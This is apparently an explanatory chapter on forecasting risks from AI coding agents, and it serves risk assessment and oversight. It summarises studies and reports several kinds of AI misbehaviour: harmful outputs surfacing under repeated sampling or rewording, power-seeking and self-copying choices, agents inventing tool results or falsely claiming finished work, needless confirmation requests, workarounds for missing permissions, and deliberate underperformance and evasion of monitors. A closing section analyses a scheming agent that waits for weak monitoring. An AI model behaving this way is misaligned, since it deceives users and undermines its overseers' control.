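Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse the same request thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five fairly small models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6 per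 cent with one answer per request but only 64 per cent with 10,000, so the single-answer test would have missed the difference between the two models.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating the probability of rare events. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and then correct for the alteration:

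estimated probability = average of [harm × (probability of the answer under the real model ÷ its probability under the altered model)]

Here harm is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. Suppose a particular harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10 under the altered model and 1 in 10,000 under the real one. Each time it appears, it counts as one thousandth. In 500 samples from the altered model, it should appear about 50 times. Dividing 50 thousandths by 500 gives 1 in 10,000, which is the answer's probability under the real model. With 500 samples from the real model, the researchers would probably not have seen it.

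On the benchmarks, this method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, which the software company doesn't have because it rents its model. The experiments covered only single replies from models that don't reason before answering, so the method is untested on anything like a long coding task.

In the same experiments, rewording a request could greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. An AI system rephrased each request 25 times without trying to trick the model. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19 per cent chance with the worst of the 25 rewordings. If coding agents are anywhere near as sensitive to wording, engineers who test a missing permission with only one wording of the task may get a risk estimate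 that is wrong by several orders of magnitude.

Real users also send requests that nobody has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how dangerous the worst of, say, 100,000 requests will be from a test of only 1,000. For each tested request, they estimate the probability that it elicits the unwanted behaviour. Let Q(n) be the level that only one request in n reaches. For large n, they expect a straight line:

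log(−log Q(n)) = c − k log n

The method fits the constants c and k to the ten worst requests in the test and extends the line. For example, if the worst request in 100 has a one in a million chance (10⁻⁶) of eliciting the behaviour and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴), the exponent has shrunk by a third. The method assumes that it shrinks by a third again with each further factor of ten, which gives a forecast of about 1 in 460 for the worst request in 10,000 and 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000.

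Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger sets of requests from the same source. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts of the worst request had a larger average error, about a factor of 50 across all the test sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the tested requests.

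The researchers also applied the method to behaviours that instrumental convergence gives reason to look for. They had a model write 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding being taken offline and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no tested prompt had made the bad choice the more likely one. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in more open-ended situations.

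The method can forecast the effect of more requests, but not of new kinds of requests, because it assumes that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution. If a customer connects the coding agent to a payroll system, a line fitted to old programming tasks does not apply to the new payroll tasks.

### Forecasts checked against real use

The most direct way to check a forecast is to compare it with what happens after the model is released. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, building on the company's production evaluations of December 2025. They took recent ChatGPT conversations with the old model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader labeled the replies, and the share with a given fault was the forecast. After the release, the same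 grader labeled real conversations with the new model.

They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they recorded forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They revised these forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. Here are five of them, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
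|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Claiming to have finished work it had not | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast for the browser trick was too low by a factor of 21, and Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method. For 11 of the 20 categories, the simulation was more accurate than a forecast that repeated the old model's rates, but it was no more accurate on average. It was more useful when rates changed, coming closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

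The simulation also correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes across three releases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts. This is probably the most useful result for a company deciding whether to switch models.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Copying the product is harder for a coding agent, because its next step depends on what its tools return. Testers also cannot safely connect an unreleased model to live systems, because it might cause the damage they are trying to predict.

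Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. They gave that model the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model compared real and simulated runs and mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, about what guessing would give. Without the extra material, it did so 11.6 per cent of the time. This shows that the simulation is realistic, but not yet that its forecasts for coding agents are accurate.

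In a simple version of this method, the software company's engineers could replay last month's tasks in copies of the repository before switching to a new model, and compare the two models' actions. Short replays would miss what a model does hours into a run. OpenAI advises, in its account of long-running models, that tests should match both the mix of tasks and the length of runs in real use.

Outsiders can use public records instead of private ones. Williams and colleagues also made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that governments and independent researchers need ways to evaluate models under realistic conditions.

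Even large samples miss rare problems. The team examined about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. By the 3/n rule, that would rule out any new problem more frequent than about 1 in 230,000 conversations. The team claims only to rule out those more frequent than 1 in 35,000, because it assumes that its audit reliably notices a new problem only after ten appearances, and it allows for up to ten new problems at once. In a deployment with a million conversations a month, a problem just below that threshold would occur almost 29 times a month. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

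A forecasting method also needs a track record, which developers can easily lose when they improve their tools. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but by the time it released GPT-5.6, it had changed the simulation too much to check them fairly. When OpenAI used the new simulation to simulate GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations, the typical error was a factor of 1.2. This error measures how well the simulation reproduces the product, but not how well it predicts a model nobody has used yet.

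### How people supervise agents

The last factor, the chance that nothing stops a harmful act, depends on people as well as monitors. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions. After 750 sessions, they do so in more than 40 per cent.

Suppose a harmful act gets through 40 per cent of the time when users approve each step and 90 per cent of the time when approval is automatic. If 20 per cent of sessions use automatic approval, the chance that nothing stops the act is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5, as in the example. If users become more comfortable with the model and that share rises to 40 per cent, the chance rises to 0.6. The company would then expect 0.6 events a month instead of 0.5, even though the model hasn't changed.

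Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they are still watching but now supervise differently, which could offset some of the extra risk. But an interruption helps only if it comes before the damage, and many of the interruptions had nothing to do with safety. In 17 per cent of them, for example, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

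The Claude Code data are also relevant to exposure: when the agent stopped on its own, it was asking for missing passwords or access about 12 per cent of the time. The invented figure of one run in 10,000 for a missing permission may therefore be much too low. It is encouraging that the agent often asks, but the 12 per cent figure leaves out the times when it looked for a workaround without asking.

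Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million individual actions by agents that customers built themselves. About 80 per cent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73 per cent seemed to have some human involvement, and only 0.8 per cent seemed irreversible. But a run can include many actions, so the share of runs with an irreversible action could be much higher. If each run took 100 actions and the irreversible ones were spread randomly, about 55 per cent of runs would contain at least one. They probably aren't spread randomly, but Anthropic can't tell because it has no reliable way to link a customer's separate requests into runs.

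The software company can therefore start with averages across thousands of customers, but its own logs are better for estimating its risk. Almost half of the actions in Anthropic's sample involved software engineering, so the averages are even less informative about an agent in a hospital or a bank.

### What a forecaster needs

Each factor calls for its own evidence, and different events make that evidence out of date.

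| Factor | Evidence | What would void the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Usage logs and sales plans | A large new customer |
| Exposure | The mix and length of tasks, and a sample of real runs that someone has checked for the risky situation | Harder tasks, or users with other habits |
| Propensity | Repeated trials with the same model, instructions and tools, in many wordings | A new model version or new instructions |
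| Affordances | A list of permissions, stored passwords and network connections, tested by someone who tries to get past them | A new tool or connection |
| Nothing stops it | Drills in which staff plant harmful actions and count how many get through | More automatic approval, fewer reviewers, or a model that is better at hiding its actions |

Some changes invalidate several figures at once. If the company gives the agent an email account, that changes its affordances, the situations it encounters, and perhaps what it tries to do in them. Figures can also drift without any deliberate change. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although updates to the model's instructions may explain part of this.

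Managers can check the whole estimate against records of incidents and near misses. In the example, the agent is expected to make five attempts a month to find another way in, but to do damage only once every two months. Three months of logs should therefore contain about 15 attempts. If managers find 60, at least one of the figures is badly wrong, and they learn this before there has been enough damage to reveal the error.

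Records also reveal harms that nobody thought to include. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using a reasoning model to find such failures from users' responses. For example, a customer who writes "I didn't ask you to touch that" has reported an incident, even if the company has no category for it. OpenAI built new tests from failures it had observed in a long-running model, and reports that improving the model's results on those tests also led to safer behaviour in use.

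### An agent that waits

All these methods treat the agent's past behaviour as a fair sample of what it will do later, but a schemer might behave well until it sees a good opportunity. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the coding agent's model is a schemer that works as carefully as an honest model until then. A million clean runs are then equally likely whether the model is a schemer or honest, so by Bayes' theorem the probability that it is a schemer is still 1 per cent afterwards.

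Redwood Research makes this objection to alignment assessments in general. It suggests measuring the abilities a model would need in order to hide its aims, so that developers know how much to trust an assessment that finds no misalignment.

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so undetected, and when they asked it to carry out sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. These findings don't show that Astra tries to hide anything on its own, but a lack of observed misbehavior is weaker evidence of safety for a model that can do these things than for one that can't.

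A schemer's propensity isn't a fixed number, which makes the multiplication difficult. On Carlsmith's account, it depends on the agent's estimate of its chance of success, and therefore on the last two factors, the chance of getting in and the chance of not being stopped. Suppose the agent never tries when its chance of success is below 0.3, and tries 90 per cent of the time when the chance is higher. In the example, the chance is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, so the logs contain no attempts. Then the company widens the agent's access and lets its monitoring lapse. The two factors rise to 0.8 and 0.9, which raises the chance of success to 0.72. A forecaster who relied on the earlier logs would still predict no events, but the multiplication now gives about 65 a month.

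General theories of agency are useful here because they give a reason to expect that wider access, weaker monitoring or a longer-term goal could change the behaviour of an agent that has been harmless so far. The company should repeat its tests after any such change, however many clean runs it has. The theories don't supply the threshold of 0.3 or the 1 per cent chance that the model is a schemer, and researchers' estimates of that chance differ enormously.

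Because this risk is so uncertain, the managers should list it separately rather than average it into the monthly figure. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is a schemer, and a schemer has a 10 per cent chance of getting an opportunity it would take in the coming year, the chance of an attempt that year is 0.1 per cent. This is far below the rate of six ordinary events a year in the example, but a schemer could act through many copies at once and choose the moment when recovery is hardest.

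The same suspicion applies to any employee with a spotless record, and companies deal with it by limiting what one person can destroy. The software company can do the same with its agent. If the company keeps recent backups where no copy of the agent can reach them, it can restore a wiped database whether the agent was careless or had been waiting for a chance to do damage.
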